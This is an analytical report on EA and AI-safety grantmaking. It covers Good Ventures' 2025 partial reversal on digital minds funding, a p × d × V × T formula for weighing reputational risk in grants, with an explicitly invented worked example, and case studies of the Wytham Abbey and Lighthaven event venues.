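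### The partial reversal of October 2025

On 1 October 2025, just over 15 months after the exit, Open Philanthropy announced that Good Ventures was again willing to support work on digital minds. The foundation would also consider a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work and a couple of smaller areas, such as macrostrategy, case by case. Open Philanthropy did not consider this a huge change, because it was already working with more donors who could fund what Good Ventures would not.

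The announcement didn't explain the change of mind, but several reasons are plausible. Digital minds had become a more respectable subject. *Digital Sentience Funding Opportunities* pointed out that 22 of the 123 pages in Anthropic's published description of its Claude 4 models were about whether the models might deserve moral consideration. A small research grant is less likely to embarrass anyone once a leading AI company is discussing the question in public. A Republican administration had also taken office, which made conservative policy groups more useful. Good Ventures' leaders may also have had more time.

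The update did not mention insects, shrimp, wild animals or the rationality community, and those areas stayed closed. Moskovitz had said he was unconvinced by insect welfare and did not want to be responsible for the rationality community, but he had described digital minds as within the circle of moral concern. This fits his claim that conviction mattered as much as publicity, although two or three areas are too few to prove it.

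A reversal after 15 months may come too late for grantees, because a small research group can rarely go that long without its main funder, and its staff will have found other jobs. News of the reopening was also uncertain: *Digital Minds in 2025*, a review of the year in the field, said only that Good Ventures "appears now open" to such work. A funder that excludes an area because of its reputation could set a date to review the decision, since public opinion of an unusual subject can change within a year or two.

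Moskovitz has since funded a project of Habryka's through a 2026 pledge to Lightcone Commons, a multi-donor scheme. This is apparently the project that *Oliver Habryka interview good discourse needs leadership* describes as a $35-million-a-quarter attempt to reform grantmaking. In 2024, Moskovitz had said that critics would hold him responsible for whatever an intermediary did with his money. Either he now minds being held responsible less, or he finds it easier to accept when other donors share the decision.

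## Putting a number on reputational risk in a grant estimate

A funder that counts the harm a grant could do to other projects also has to decide how much weight to give it. None of the funders discussed below is known to have published a figure for reputational harm, and the AI safety funders among them seem to rely on overall judgement. A funder can still make a rough estimate from the probability of a scandal, the size of the loss and how long it would last. The estimate is too uncertain for ranking similar grants, but a funder can use it to work out how likely a scandal would have to be to outweigh a grant's benefits.

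### What funders say they do

Coefficient Giving's staff often make rough calculations before they recommend a grant. In the organisation's work on health and incomes, the basic method is to multiply the benefits per year by the number of years they last and by the chance of success, then divide by the cost (Hickman, 2025, *Guide to Back-of-the-Envelope Calculations for Global Health and Wellbeing*). This formula has no term for harm to other organisations. Open Philanthropy's *How We Use Back-of-the-Envelope Calculations in Our Grantmaking* (2025) adds that staff also weigh a grantee's leadership, its track record and strategic considerations that are hard to quantify. Staff could consider reputation at this stage, but neither guide lists it.

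An older list for grantmakers, *Questions We Ask Ourselves Before Making a Grant* (Levine, 2019), also leaves out reputational risk. It covers the need a grant would meet, the people it would empower, its size, its cost-effectiveness and how to judge it afterwards. Staff also had to imagine a thoughtful friend who expected the grant to have no impact, and answer that friend's argument. But a grant that causes a scandal can do harm, and a friend who expected harm would raise different objections.

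Open Philanthropy said in a 2016 essay that it did not avoid controversial positions. The essay described "hits-based giving", its term for accepting many failures in order to fund a few enormous successes. It also advised deciding how cautiously to proceed based on how much damage a project could do in the worst plausible case. That is close to a reputational check, although the essay gave no method for measuring the damage.

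Such a check can fail if the funder considers only the risk to itself. In *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*, Alexander Berger admitted making this mistake with the grant for the Wytham Abbey conference venue. As co-chief executive, he had not objected to the grant because he thought it "wasn't a major risk to Open Philanthropy institutionally", and he had missed the harm to people and organisations that had nothing to do with the venue.

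Any reputational screening at Coefficient Giving probably happens almost entirely before conditional approval, when there may be no formal refusal to count. According to its *Grantmaking Process*, senior staff approve a grant conditionally before a funding partner carries out legal checks, and over 99.5% of conditionally approved grants receive the money. Most of the exceptions were at the grantee's request.

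Each LTFF manager could veto any grant, according to one manager in *Could the Fund managers explain how they manage conflicts of interest*. The veto wasn't specific to reputational risk, and managers set a high bar for using it against a grant that a colleague was championing. Informal caution may have mattered more. In *Closing the LTFF*, the fund's lead describes gradually limiting what to consider to fit the operational realities of the Centre for Effective Altruism, which housed the fund. The lead thought this was a reasonable tradeoff for the centre, but gave it as one of three reasons for leaving. When EA Funds announced the LTFF's successor, it promised to tolerate failure but didn't say how it would treat a grant that might embarrass others.

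SFF evaluators put numbers on their overall judgement of each application. They enter a curve showing how valuable they think each additional dollar would be, and they revise their curves as they talk to one another. The donor then decides how far to trust each evaluator and can adjust the final amounts. An evaluator who fears a scandal can lower the curve, but nobody reading the results can tell how much of a low valuation is due to reputation.

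No single sceptic can stop a Survival and Flourishing Fund grant in this way. In 2025, evaluators in the fund's main track recommended $46,000 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest groups working on AI risk. Evaluators in the fairness track recommended nothing, and those in the freedom track recommended about $1.56 million, bringing the total to $1.6 million. The evaluators' reasons aren't public and may have had nothing to do with reputation, but if each of them had held a veto, the institute might have received nothing.

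GiveWell, which evaluates global health charities, relies more heavily on numerical estimates than any of these funders. Its models are useful here mainly as examples of how to account for uncertainty and other donors' behaviour.

The MacArthur Foundation, a large American funder, comes closest to having a written rule on reputation, though only for grantees and contractors charged with a crime. Its *Integrity, Rule of Law, and the Freedom to Give* says the foundation will respond to an indictment according to the circumstances, not automatically. Staff consider whether the alleged conduct affects the foundation's money, the integrity of the organisation it funded, or the foundation's "legal or reputational standing". Like Berger's reasoning, this last consideration leaves out the standing of the funder's other grantees.

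Coefficient may have internal figures that it doesn't share. Open Philanthropy warned years ago that it could not fully explain its thinking in public, and that publishing information on controversial subjects could harm its programmes. Publishing a list of the grantees it considered most likely to cause a scandal would certainly harm those programmes.

### The formula

The expected reputational cost of a grant is the sum, over each kind of scandal the funder considers, of

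p × d × V × T

where

- p is the probability of the scandal that the grant adds
- d is the fraction of their value that the affected projects would lose
- V is the value those projects produce in a year
- T is the number of years the loss would last.

This has the same form as Hickman's calculation of benefits, so a funder can subtract one from the other if both are in the same units. A convenient unit is a dollar spent at the funding bar. If a project costs $2 million and does as much good as $5 million of grants at the bar, its surplus is $3 million. Similarly, V is $120 million if the affected projects together do as much good each year as $120 million of grants at the bar.

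An estimate can be meaningless if it measures a grant's benefits and its harm to other projects in different units. Coefficient's health and wellbeing team measures benefits in a unit equal to the value of giving $1 to somebody who earns $50,000 a year, and its funding bar is slightly over 2,000 of these units per dollar spent. Measuring a grant's benefits in these units but the harm to other projects in budget dollars would understate the harm by a factor of about 2,000.

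V should cover every project that a scandal would harm, including other funders' projects, but not the whole field. A scandal at a student programme might hurt other student programmes and policy fellowships with the same backers, but hardly affect a university laboratory. V should exclude the proposed project because the estimate of its benefits already includes its chance of failure. The funder can add its own losses, such as staff time spent answering reporters, as a separate item.

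The loss d is usually an average over very different projects. Suppose policy groups account for $20 million of the $120 million and would lose 60% of their value because officials stopped meeting them, while research groups account for the other $100 million and would lose 12%. Each set would lose $12 million a year, so the average loss is 20%, but half of the harm would fall on policy groups, which account for only a sixth of the value.

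T is the number of years the loss would last if it stayed constant and then ended. If the loss instead fades steadily to zero over six years, the total harm equals three years at the full loss, so T is 3.

### A worked example

All the figures in this example are invented. A funder is considering a $2 million grant to a residential training programme, which it thinks has a surplus of $3 million. It worries about two kinds of scandal, a minor one (an embarrassing newspaper story about spending) and a major one (fraud by the programme's director).

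| | Minor scandal | Major scandal |
|---|---|---|
| Added probability (p) | 1% | 0.5% |
| Fraction of value lost (d) | 2% | 20% |
| Yearly value of affected projects (V) | $120m | $120m |
| Years the loss lasts (T) | 2 | 3 |
| Loss if the scandal happens | $4.8m | $72m |
| Expected cost | $48,000 | $360,000 |

The total expected cost is $408,000, about 14% of the surplus. That leaves about $2.6 million, so the funder should make the grant.

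The 0.5% is little more than a guess, so it helps to find the probability at which the decision would change. This break-even probability is the surplus divided by the loss if the scandal happens. For the major scandal it is $3 million divided by $72 million, or about 4%, and subtracting the cost of the minor scandal first hardly changes it. Whether the chance of fraud is 0.3% or 0.7% therefore doesn't affect the decision. The funder only has to judge whether the grant adds more than about a 1 in 25 chance, and people who know the director and have seen the accounts can reasonably answer that.

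The minor scandal would cost $4.8 million, so it could change the decision by itself only if its probability exceeded 60%, which is implausible. Even if it were twice as likely and twice as harmful as the funder thinks, its expected cost would be $192,000, about half the major scandal's.

The next table varies the major scandal's probability and the fraction of value lost, with V and T unchanged. The last column gives the probability at which this scandal alone would cancel the $3 million surplus.

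| Fraction lost (d) | p = 0.1% | p = 0.5% | p = 2% | p = 5% | Break-even p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $18,000 | $90,000 | $360,000 | $900,000 | 17% |
| 10% | $36,000 | $180,000 | $720,000 | $1.8m | 8% |
| 20% | $72,000 | $360,000 | $1.44m | $3.6m | 4% |
| 40% | $144,000 | $720,000 | $2.88m | $7.2m | 2% |

Most of the expected cost comes from tail risk, a small probability of a very large loss. The major scandal is half as likely as the minor one but accounts for 88% of the total. An even rarer scandal could matter nearly as much. If the grant also added a 1 in 1,000 chance of a scandal that halved the value of the affected projects for five years, the expected cost would rise by another $300,000. A funder that tries to predict critical articles but never asks who checks the bank account is therefore neglecting the larger risk.

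In an expected value calculation, a 0.5% chance of losing $72 million counts the same as a certain loss of $360,000. Some funders will reasonably consider the first worse, since a field that loses a fifth of its output for three years may not recover what it lost. They can give the major scandal extra weight, but in this example they would have to weight it about eight times as heavily before the grant stopped being worthwhile.

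### Where the inputs could come from

Nobody has measured d or T for AI safety projects, so the first guesses must come from the studies of companies and charities. A funder can improve these guesses by asking its grantees. Levine describes asking organisations whether they would rather have a grant of their own or have Open Philanthropy pay for a service to the whole field. Coefficient could similarly ask policy fellowships how much of their next grant they would give up to avoid association with a risky project. Some would exaggerate to keep a rival from getting money, but if most answered "nothing", that would be strong evidence that d is small.

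A funder's own history can put an upper limit on p. If n similar grants have led to no major scandal, the funder can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/n. To rule out the 4% break-even rate in the example, it would need 75 similar grants without a major scandal. A large funder could have that many, but scandals can take years to come out, and a grant that worries people may be unlike the previous 75.

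Hickman reports that a review of about 1,000 staff predictions found them fairly accurate but slightly optimistic: events they gave about a 40% chance happened about 35% of the time. This is weak evidence that staff can accurately predict events with a 0.5% chance. If staff gave 1,000 grants a 0.5% chance of a major scandal and were right, they would see about five scandals. If the true rate were twice as high, they would see about ten, and with so few scandals it would be hard to tell the two rates apart.

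The formula works badly for small grants, because the harm a scandal does depends little on how much the funder paid. The LTFF's successor, the Transformative AI Fund, typically makes grants of less than $150,000, and its staff believe a first $25,000 often determines whether a pilot project happens. Suppose such a grant has a surplus of $50,000 and a scandal could cause the same $72 million loss. The grant breaks even if the probability of a scandal is 0.07%, or about 1 in 1,400.

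No funder can estimate a probability that small. The LTFF made more than 820 grants between 2017 and 2026. Even if none had led to a major scandal, the fund could conclude only that the rate was probably below 0.37%, about five times the break-even rate. A small project may also be too obscure to cause a $72 million loss, but that is another guess. A fund that makes many small grants would do better to estimate the risk of the whole programme. Two hundred grants like this one have a combined surplus of $10 million, so the break-even chance of a major scandal among them is about 14%, which managers can at least compare with their experience.

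### Errors that distort the estimate

*Lost funding is easy to count twice.* Suppose a scandal leads a donor to withdraw $1 million from a policy institute, which then cancels $1 million of research. The loss is $1 million, because the donation mattered only for the research it would have paid for. An analyst who adds the lost donation to the lost research would wrongly count a loss of $2 million.

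The loss is smaller still if the money does some good elsewhere. GiveWell adjusts its estimates for what other funders would have done. It thinks there is a meaningful chance, for example, that others, such as the Global Fund, would pay for Malaria Consortium's work if GiveWell did not. Similarly, if the donor who left the policy institute after the scandal funds a slightly less useful AI safety group instead, the field loses only the difference. If Coefficient replaces the missing $1 million, the institute loses nothing, but whatever else Coefficient would have funded with that money is lost.

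The estimate should exclude harm that would have happened without the grant. The training programme might go ahead with another funder's money, and its director might steal from that funder instead. Suppose the chance of a major scandal is 3% without the grant and 3.5% with it. The grant adds 0.5 percentage points, so the expected cost is $360,000. An analyst who used the full 3.5% would get $2.52 million, which is seven times too much, and might well refuse the grant.

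The funder has to make the same assumption about whether the benefits depend on its money as it does about the harm. Hickman explains that Coefficient assumes most achievements would have happened eventually, so by default it credits a grant with bringing them forward by five years. If the funder thinks nobody else would support the training programme, and assumes that without the grant it would close and cause no scandal, it can count all the benefits but must also count the whole 3.5%.

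The Trump administration's campaign against EA in 2026 would very probably have happened whether or not a funder had made any one grant. A new grant could give critics a better example, but that would do much less harm than the whole campaign.

*One scandal can affect several grants if they share people or institutions.* If two unrelated projects each have a 0.5% risk of a major scandal, the chance that both have one is 1 in 40,000. If the same person controls both projects' bank accounts, the chance may be close to 1 in 200. A funder that assumes the risks are independent will badly underestimate how often several of its grants go wrong together.

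Shared connections also make it difficult to assess grants one at a time. Suppose ten projects use the same organisation to hold their money. If the funder counts the full risk of fraud there against each grant, it counts the same risk ten times. But if it counts only the risk each grant adds, it may find almost none, because the other nine grants already expose it to that fraud. It should estimate the risk for the ten grants together and count it once. Sharing an organisation in this way is common. SFF's 2025 recommendations named one charity, Ashgro, as the recipient for at least eight projects or programmes. Nothing suggests a problem at Ashgro, but a careful check of its accounts would protect all of them.

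*Refusing a grant can also damage a funder's reputation.* Habryka warned Moskovitz that it can discourage unusual research and encourage critics. People with good judgement may also leave, as the LTFF's lead did, partly because of institutional friction. The same formula can account for some of these effects. If refusing the training programme carried a 10% chance of reducing the value of the affected projects by 1% for a year, the expected cost would be $120,000. Subtracting this from the $408,000 expected reputational cost of making the grant leaves a net cost of $288,000. A project can also improve the reputation of related projects, and the funder should count that as a benefit.

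*The total looks more exact than it is.* Founders Pledge, which advises donors, warned that its rough estimates of fundraising organisations "could easily be off by a factor of 2 to 3". Guesses about scandals are surely no better. If p, d and T are each three times too low, the expected cost of the major scandal is 27 times too low, and should be $9.7 million instead of $360,000. If the three errors are independent, they will partly cancel, and the comparable error in the total is about sevenfold, which gives a range of roughly $50,000 to $2.4 million. The grant is worthwhile throughout that range, though only just at the top. It is more honest to report the result as "probably under $2.4 million" than as $408,000.

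Changing one input at a time can understate the risk in a grant estimate. Open Philanthropy estimated that a grant of about $350,000 for a quick method of detecting lead in paint would produce benefits worth about 6,500 times its cost. It reported that the return would stay above its threshold of about 2,000 if any one input took its pessimistic value. If all the published inputs took their pessimistic values together, the return would fall to about 530 times the cost. That combination is unlikely, so the result doesn't mean the grant was a mistake. But the inputs for reputational risk may well go wrong together, because a scandal that does more damage than expected will probably also last longer.

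Funders also tend to underestimate the risk in the grants they choose. A grant whose danger the staff have missed looks better than an equally good grant whose danger they noticed, so the funder is more likely to choose it. Statisticians call this the optimizer's curse. *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* says that GiveWell mostly deals with the problem by adjusting key inputs sceptically instead of taking data at face value. A funder can do the same by raising p for proposals that look exceptionally good and that nobody outside its circle has examined.

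### Discount, review threshold or veto

A numerical discount subtracts the expected reputational cost from every grant's value. Its main advantage is that everyone can see how much caution went into a decision, so a grantmaker and a donor are less likely to apply the same caution twice. It also lets funders support a risky project if its value is high enough. Under a discount of $408,000, the training programme passes, but an equally risky programme with a surplus of $300,000 fails.

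The discount should be an amount of money, not a fixed percentage. A rule that took 25% off the surplus of every risky grant would remove $750,000 from the training programme and $12,500 from a grant with a surplus of $50,000, even if a scandal at either would do the same harm. But staff can easily adjust the uncertain inputs to any discount until they get the answer they already wanted. A week is also too long to spend estimating the risk of a $25,000 grant.

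Crossing a threshold leads to a review, and the funder decides afterwards. MacArthur treats an indictment this way because prosecutors sometimes bring charges for political reasons. If an indictment automatically ended funding, anyone able to bring charges could shut down a grantee. Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* has a similar graduated procedure, in which the funder's lawyers can recommend telling the other approvers about a conflict, bringing in an independent reviewer or removing the investigator from the case. The policy covers the perception of unfairness as well as actual bias, so Coefficient has already written rules for one reputational problem.

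The threshold for reputation could be the size of the loss if a scandal happened, such as $10 million, because d, V and T are a little easier to judge than a very small p. Simple warning signs would be quicker to use, and might include a director with sole control of the money, a large visible purchase, a key partner that could leave at short notice, or an officer shared with another grantee.

A review can also reduce the risk, which a discount can't do. In the example, requiring a second signature on payments might halve the probability of fraud and save $180,000 in expected cost. A review that costs $20,000 in staff time is worth doing if it has more than a one in nine chance of leading to such a change.

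A threshold fails if staff treat it as a prohibition. According to Habryka in *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me*, this is roughly what happened at Open Philanthropy. A funder can guard against this by naming a reviewer who has time for the job, setting a deadline, and counting how many grants reach the reviewer and how many pass. If either number is very low, the threshold is working as a prohibition.

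A veto lets one person or one rule stop a grant, whatever its benefits. It is quick, and someone who knows something confidential, such as a complaint about a director, can act on it without revealing the source. It also prevents the most optimistic evaluator from imposing a risk on everyone else.

The drawback of a veto is that it gives control to the most pessimistic evaluator instead. If each of five managers has an independent 5% chance of wrongly objecting to a good grant, at least one will object 23% of the time. Open Philanthropy's case against avoiding controversy is also strongest against vetoes. A veto on controversial grants would have stopped Katharine McCormick's funding of the contraceptive pill, which Open Philanthropy cites as an example. The pill's crucial early research depended on her alone, at a time when the subject was too controversial for the government and other funders.

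In the worked example, a funder that rejected any grant that could cause a major scandal would give up $3 million of value to avoid an expected cost of $408,000. A veto makes more sense when the funder has evidence of dishonesty, the grant would be illegal, or the project refuses to show its accounts. In those cases the probability of a scandal may well be above break-even, and the applicant can usually fix or explain the problem.

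Forwarding an application is a softer option. EA Funds has told applicants who want a private grant that it may ask to pass their application to private donors or other large funders if it is uncomfortable using its own money. This suits cases where the discomfort is particular to one fund. If the project could harm the whole field, the fund should send its risk assessment to the new funder along with the application.

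A review threshold seems the best default for most funders. It adds no work on the many grants that raise no concern, and staff need to do the break-even calculation only for the few that do.

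## Judging conspicuous spending: the event venues Wytham Abbey and Lighthaven

A large, visible purchase is one of the warning signs that can send a grant to review. The best-known such purchases linked to AI safety are two event venues. Wytham Abbey, a manor house near Oxford, became a common example of self-indulgence in EA before its owner sold it at a heavy loss. Lighthaven, a former hotel in Berkeley, has also had bad press, but it is still open and comes close to covering its costs. Bad publicity probably contributed less to Wytham Abbey's closure than many people assumed. The house cost more to run than Open Philanthropy was willing to pay after FTX collapsed.

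### Why Open Philanthropy paid for a manor house

Open Philanthropy recommended two grants totalling £17.3 million (about $23.2 million) for Effective Ventures, the British charity then called the Centre for Effective Altruism, to buy, renovate and run Wytham Abbey. Open Philanthropy committed the money in November 2021, and the charity completed the purchase in April 2022 for about £14.9 million. The house dates from 1480 and has a Grade I listing, the strictest level of protection for historic buildings in England. The idea was to copy the conference centres that the Rockefeller and Brocher foundations support, where researchers meet for several days away from their offices.

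Claire Zabel, who investigated the grant for Open Philanthropy, explained the reasoning in December 2022. Her team had surveyed about 200 people who worked on or were interested in long-term risks, and many said that in-person events had strongly influenced them. The projects her team supported ran dozens of events a year. In late 2021, money was plentiful and grantmakers were few, so the team was experimenting with approving ready-to-go proposals by default.

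Zabel also modelled the amount at stake as somewhere in the low millions, not the full £17 million, because the charity could resell the house. She thought it unlikely that most of the investment would be lost. In the project's own calculations, buying ranged from moderately cheaper than renting to slightly more expensive. Open Philanthropy and the charity agreed in advance that the charity would sell the venue if it proved less cost-effective than the alternatives.

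Zabel sat on the charity's board while she assessed its grant. One forum contributor with long experience of charities was astounded that the same person could be on both sides of a £10 million transaction, and pointed out that a colleague could have done the assessment. Another replied that Zabel gained nothing personally and effectively represented the funder on the board, so Open Philanthropy could reasonably accept the conflict. That may be right, but a second investigator would have cost very little compared with the house.

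### How the house became a "castle"

The purchase was public knowledge by August 2022, when the *New Yorker* mentioned that the Centre for Effective Altruism had bought "a palatial estate near Oxford". Few people seem to have minded until early December, about three weeks after FTX filed for bankruptcy, when a critic of EA posted about the house on Twitter. An EA Forum user who had skimmed past the *New Yorker* sentence that summer now felt "shocked, angry and upset", and asked why nobody had announced the purchase. The grant was in Open Philanthropy's backlog of grants to publish.

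Nothing about the house changed between August and December, so FTX probably explains much of the difference in reaction. Chemical accidents likewise did more harm to innocent companies after the Bhopal disaster than before it. None of the money for the house came from FTX, but people still associate the two. Civil Society's *Historic manor house sold by crypto-backed charity for under £6m* (2026) calls the charity "crypto-backed" in its headline, although the article describes the grant for the house as "non-crypto support".

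Open Philanthropy considered the risk of bad publicity before making the grant, but mostly the risk to itself. Zabel called it a mistake not to have discussed the risk to other organisations more. She had thought of the house as a resource for people working on existential risk, and had not thought enough about how the owner's name would make it look like an EA project. Alexander Berger, then co-chief executive, made the same mistake.

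### The sale and the loss

In early 2024 Open Philanthropy asked Effective Ventures to sell Wytham Abbey. The charity stopped running the venue at the end of April and put it on the market in May. No buyer offered close to what the charity had paid, and by 2025 the asking price had fallen below £6 million. The sale went through on 11 November 2025. Civil Society, citing the charity's accounts, reports that the price was £5.95 million.

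The capital loss was therefore about £8.95 million (roughly $12 million at the exchange rate Open Philanthropy used for the grants), or 60% of the purchase price. This was several times what Zabel had expected to be at stake. Effective Ventures blamed the market for country estates. It chose not to wait for a recovery because that would have meant speculating on property prices instead of supporting its projects.

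Oliver Habryka, whose organisation owns Lighthaven, predicted in 2024 that Wytham Abbey would either stand empty for a long time or sell at a huge discount, and both happened. He argued that the charity should keep holding events there until it found a buyer. Bookings six months ahead would not get in the way of a sale, he reasoned, because a buyer would expect to wait months for possession anyway. His advice was good only if the events were worth more than they cost to run, and Open Philanthropy had found in its evaluation that they were not.

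### Owning compared with renting

Effective Ventures never published full accounts for the venue, so any comparison with renting depends on assumptions. The ones used here are:

- The £2.4 million of the grant left after the purchase paid for £1.2 million of renovation and two years of running costs at £600,000 a year.
- Money tied up in the house could have earned 5% a year elsewhere, which is £745,000 on £14.9 million.
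- A typical event has 25 guests for four nights.
- Renting costs £200 per person per night with meals and meeting rooms, or £20,000 per event. That is slightly above the top rate in Lightcone Infrastructure's *The Lighthaven Campus is open for bookings*, which quotes roughly $100 to $250 per person per day.

The table gives the cost of owning the house in three cases. The first is close to what Open Philanthropy hoped for in 2021. In the second, the charity uses the house for ten years and then sells it for £5.95 million. The third is what happened, with two years of events and about three years and seven months of ownership. The costs exclude selling fees.

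| Case | Cost per year of use | Per event, 20 a year | Per event, 40 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| House and renovation keep their value | £1.35m | £67,000 | £34,000 |
| Ten years of use, then a sale at £5.95m | £2.36m | £118,000 | £59,000 |
| Two years of use, then a sale at £5.95m | £7.0m | £350,000 | £175,000 |
| Renting | £0.4m or £0.8m | £20,000 | £20,000 |

Even in the optimistic case, owning would break even with renting only at about 67 events a year, which would fill the house nearly three nights out of four. Owning has other benefits, such as saving organisers the time of finding and setting up a new venue for each event. If that time is worth £5,000 per event, the break-even point falls only to 54 events. It isn't clear how many events the house hosted. Its website at one point listed eleven workshops, though it had probably hosted others.

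The resale price matters far more than anything else in the table. With 40 events a year, the cost per event in the third case is more than five times the cost in the first. Zabel's reasoning that a building is a durable asset was sound in principle, but it needed a pessimistic estimate of the resale price, and a very pessimistic one for a protected manor house with few possible buyers.

By 2024 the purchase price no longer mattered, because the loss in value had already happened or was outside anyone's control. The choice was between keeping a house worth perhaps £6 million and selling it. At a 5% return, keeping it meant giving up only £300,000 a year, so the decision depended mainly on whether the events justified the running costs.

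### Which account explains the sale

Max Daniel, who did most of the work on Open Philanthropy's 2024 evaluation, wrote that the recommendation to sell came mainly from a cost-effectiveness analysis. Based on past events, Daniel found that running the venue had cost clearly more than Open Philanthropy would now pay for the benefits, even without counting the price of the building. The venue would have comfortably met the lower funding bar that applied before November 2022.

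Daniel then considered whether the venue might do better in future, which was a much closer call. Bad publicity counted at this stage, mostly because some organisations might not want to hold events in a house associated with the controversy. Some were more worried about being linked to EA in general than to this building. Daniel ranked publicity among the top ten considerations but outside the top three. The venue's track record, its limited number of bedrooms and bathrooms, and Open Philanthropy's views on which kinds of events are most valuable all ranked higher.

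Berger's review of 2023 emphasises reputation much more. He regretted not foreseeing that the house would become "a symbol of EA hypocrisy and self-servingness", harming groups that were not involved. He wanted a higher bar for spending that could look profligate and hurt the wider community. The grant also fell below the new funding bar, but that alone did not trouble him. A funder whose expected money has halved will always have some past grants it would no longer make, and he thought a funder with none had been too cautious before.

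Berger was mostly explaining why he should have objected to the purchase, while Daniel was explaining why Open Philanthropy should not keep paying for the venue. Many forum users read the two statements as rival explanations, and Habryka was convinced that publicity had driven the sale. But by 2024 most of the embarrassment had happened and selling could not undo it, so Berger could regret the grant because of its publicity and still have approved more money if Daniel's analysis had been favorable.

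Daniel's account is the better explanation of the sale because it comes from the person who did the analysis and includes details that a cover story would leave out. Daniel admitted that a more favourable result would have prompted a longer look at the harm to other projects, which would probably have been a moderately strong reason against renewal. Daniel also expected Open Philanthropy's leaders, and possibly Moskovitz and Tuna, to give a recommendation to keep the venue more scrutiny than usual. This probably reduced the time Daniel spent looking for ways to save it. It is a mild case of staff anticipating a donor's caution, so reputation had more influence than its place in the ranking suggests.

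Habryka's evidence was mostly second-hand and included conversations with Open Philanthropy staff, who said that reputation had become a core part of their grantmaking. That may well have been true in general, and it is consistent with Good Ventures' exit from several areas a few months later. But even a funder that didn't care about its image would have found it hard to justify a house whose running costs exceeded its benefits.

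The head of a research group that had held a retreat at Wytham raised a different objection, arguing that the anger over Wytham can't really have been about money because critics hardly ever complain when EA groups rent venues, even ones that cost more per person per day. The observation about rented venues seems right. EA Global conferences each cost around a million pounds, but their hired venues rarely draw the same criticism. A funder who wants to avoid criticism may therefore end up paying more to rent.

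Outsiders may still have had good reason to treat a manor house differently. Another forum contributor argued that it is sensible to suspect a charity is badly run when it buys a grand building and doesn't publish its calculations. The people who choose to buy a beautiful house may also enjoy it for years, which isn't true of a hall rented for a weekend. Publishing the figures in April 2022 would have removed some of this suspicion, though a journalist could still have used the photographs.

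No one has measured the harm to other groups. In a late 2023 survey, hardly any EA members called the purchase a very important reason for their dissatisfaction, so it seems to have done little lasting damage inside the movement. Some community organisers were probably bitter about defending a manor house while their own budgets shrank. Among outsiders, the clearest sign of harm is that Daniel thought some organisations might refuse to book. Wytham Abbey lost $12 million in value, and an embarrassing story would have to do a great deal of harm to match that loss.

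### Lighthaven's purchase and finances

Lighthaven is a campus of seven buildings in Berkeley, with about 30,000 square feet. Lightcone Infrastructure bought it for $16.5 million in November 2022, when it was a run-down hotel called the Rose Garden Inn. An investment company owned by Jaan Tallinn lent $20 million, secured on the property, to cover the purchase and $3.5 million of repairs. Lightcone pays 5% interest, or $1 million a year, and nothing towards the principal.

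Renovating the campus and buying a neighbouring property cost $7–8 million, about $3 million of which came from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Open Philanthropy. Builders found much more water damage and mould than Lightcone had expected. In late 2024, Habryka estimated that the project had cost about $2.5 million more than staying in Lightcone's previous rented offices would have, assuming the campus would sell for the $20 million owed on it. He thought a buyer who wanted an ordinary hotel might pay only $15 million, which would raise the extra cost to $7.5 million.

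Lighthaven now earns most of what it spends. According to Lightcone Infrastructure, the venue spent about $3.6 million in 2025, including the year's interest, and took in about $3.2 million. Donors covered the remaining $400,000. Lightcone Infrastructure's *Our 2026 Fundraiser* counts more than 35 programmes and large events in a year, so the subsidy was around $11,000 for each. Fees at this level are also evidence that the people who hold these events value them. Wytham Abbey had a grant to cover its costs, so there was less evidence of this kind for its events.

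Its position is still fragile. Lightcone put off the 2024 interest payment and paid it in 2025 out of donations, and an ordinary bank might not have allowed the delay. In December 2025 Lightcone warned that it would probably shut down and start selling Lighthaven if it raised less than $1.4 million. The fundraising page later showed $1,457,155, though donors could also give in other ways. Lightcone expected Lighthaven's revenue to be $3.5 million in 2026, enough to cover the interest, but in June bookings for the autumn were sparse.

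### Why people call Lighthaven an EA venue

A reporter who reads the public records could understandably call Lighthaven an EA venue. The FTX estate wrote in a court filing that the FTX Foundation had discussed buying the hotel as "a retreat center for the Effective Altruist community". FTX put down the $1 million deposit, Open Philanthropy helped pay for the renovation, and many people who attend events at Lighthaven also attend EA conferences. But no EA foundation bought Lighthaven, and Lightcone belongs more to the rationality community than to EA. Most of the purchase money was a loan from Tallinn that Lightcone has to repay.

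In June 2024 the *Guardian* reported these connections along with a more damaging one. It said the guests at Manifest, a conference about prediction markets that had just been held at Lighthaven, included people who had promoted eugenics or racist ideas. The same article covered the FTX estate's attempt to recover about $5 million from Lightcone.

Habryka replied on the EA Forum that Lightcone did not have $5 million of FTX money. The conference took place a year and a half after FTX failed, by which time Lightcone had long since spent its grants, so FTX's money had very little to do with the conference. His reply did not address the complaint about the speakers, which didn't depend on where the money came from.

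Manifest's organisers invited the speakers, but this only partly defends Lightcone. A venue owner can claim to be only a landlord if it charges everybody the same, and Lightcone offers lower prices to projects it considers good for the world. Outsiders can therefore reasonably ask why a particular event got a discount, or at least why Lightcone was happy to host it.

The article does not seem to have driven customers away. Lightcone Infrastructure describes 2025 as the venue's busiest year so far, and outside organisations ran almost all of the events. More than 600 people came to LessOnline, Lightcone's own conference for bloggers. Longterm Wiki's March 2026 copy of Lighthaven's page lists the MATS fellowship, Manifest and a longevity programme among the venue's users. However, this evidence covers only customers who chose to come, so it would not include a government office that would never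 consider the venue.

Some critics object to different guests. One EA Forum user urged people not to donate to Lightcone, partly because it would host people whose work on AI the user thinks could kill everyone. Banning these guests as well as controversial speakers would please both sets of critics, but the venue would lose customers and some of its reputation for open discussion.

The venue also attracts ridicule for events it does not organise. Thornton (2026), in *Public hands*, describes an evening there for people afraid that AI will kill them, and calls the campus "the rationalists' compound". Thornton dwells on the artificial grass, the craft drinks and an espresso machine worth up to $16,000. Even at $16,000, the machine would cost less than half a percent of what Lighthaven spends in a year. Small luxuries are easy to describe and photograph, so they may affect a venue's image more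 than expenses a hundred times larger.

### How the two venues differ

| | Wytham Abbey | Lighthaven |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | A charity, using a grant | A company owned by Lightcone, using a $20m loan |
| Appearance | Protected manor house from 1480 | Renovated hotel with courtyards |
| Use | Small workshops and retreats for about two years | Conferences, fellowships, offices and hotel stays since 2023 |
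| Control over guests | Few outside customers, so fairly easy | Outside organisers choose most of the guests |
| Who bears a loss | Open Philanthropy's donors | Lightcone's donors first, then Tallinn's company |

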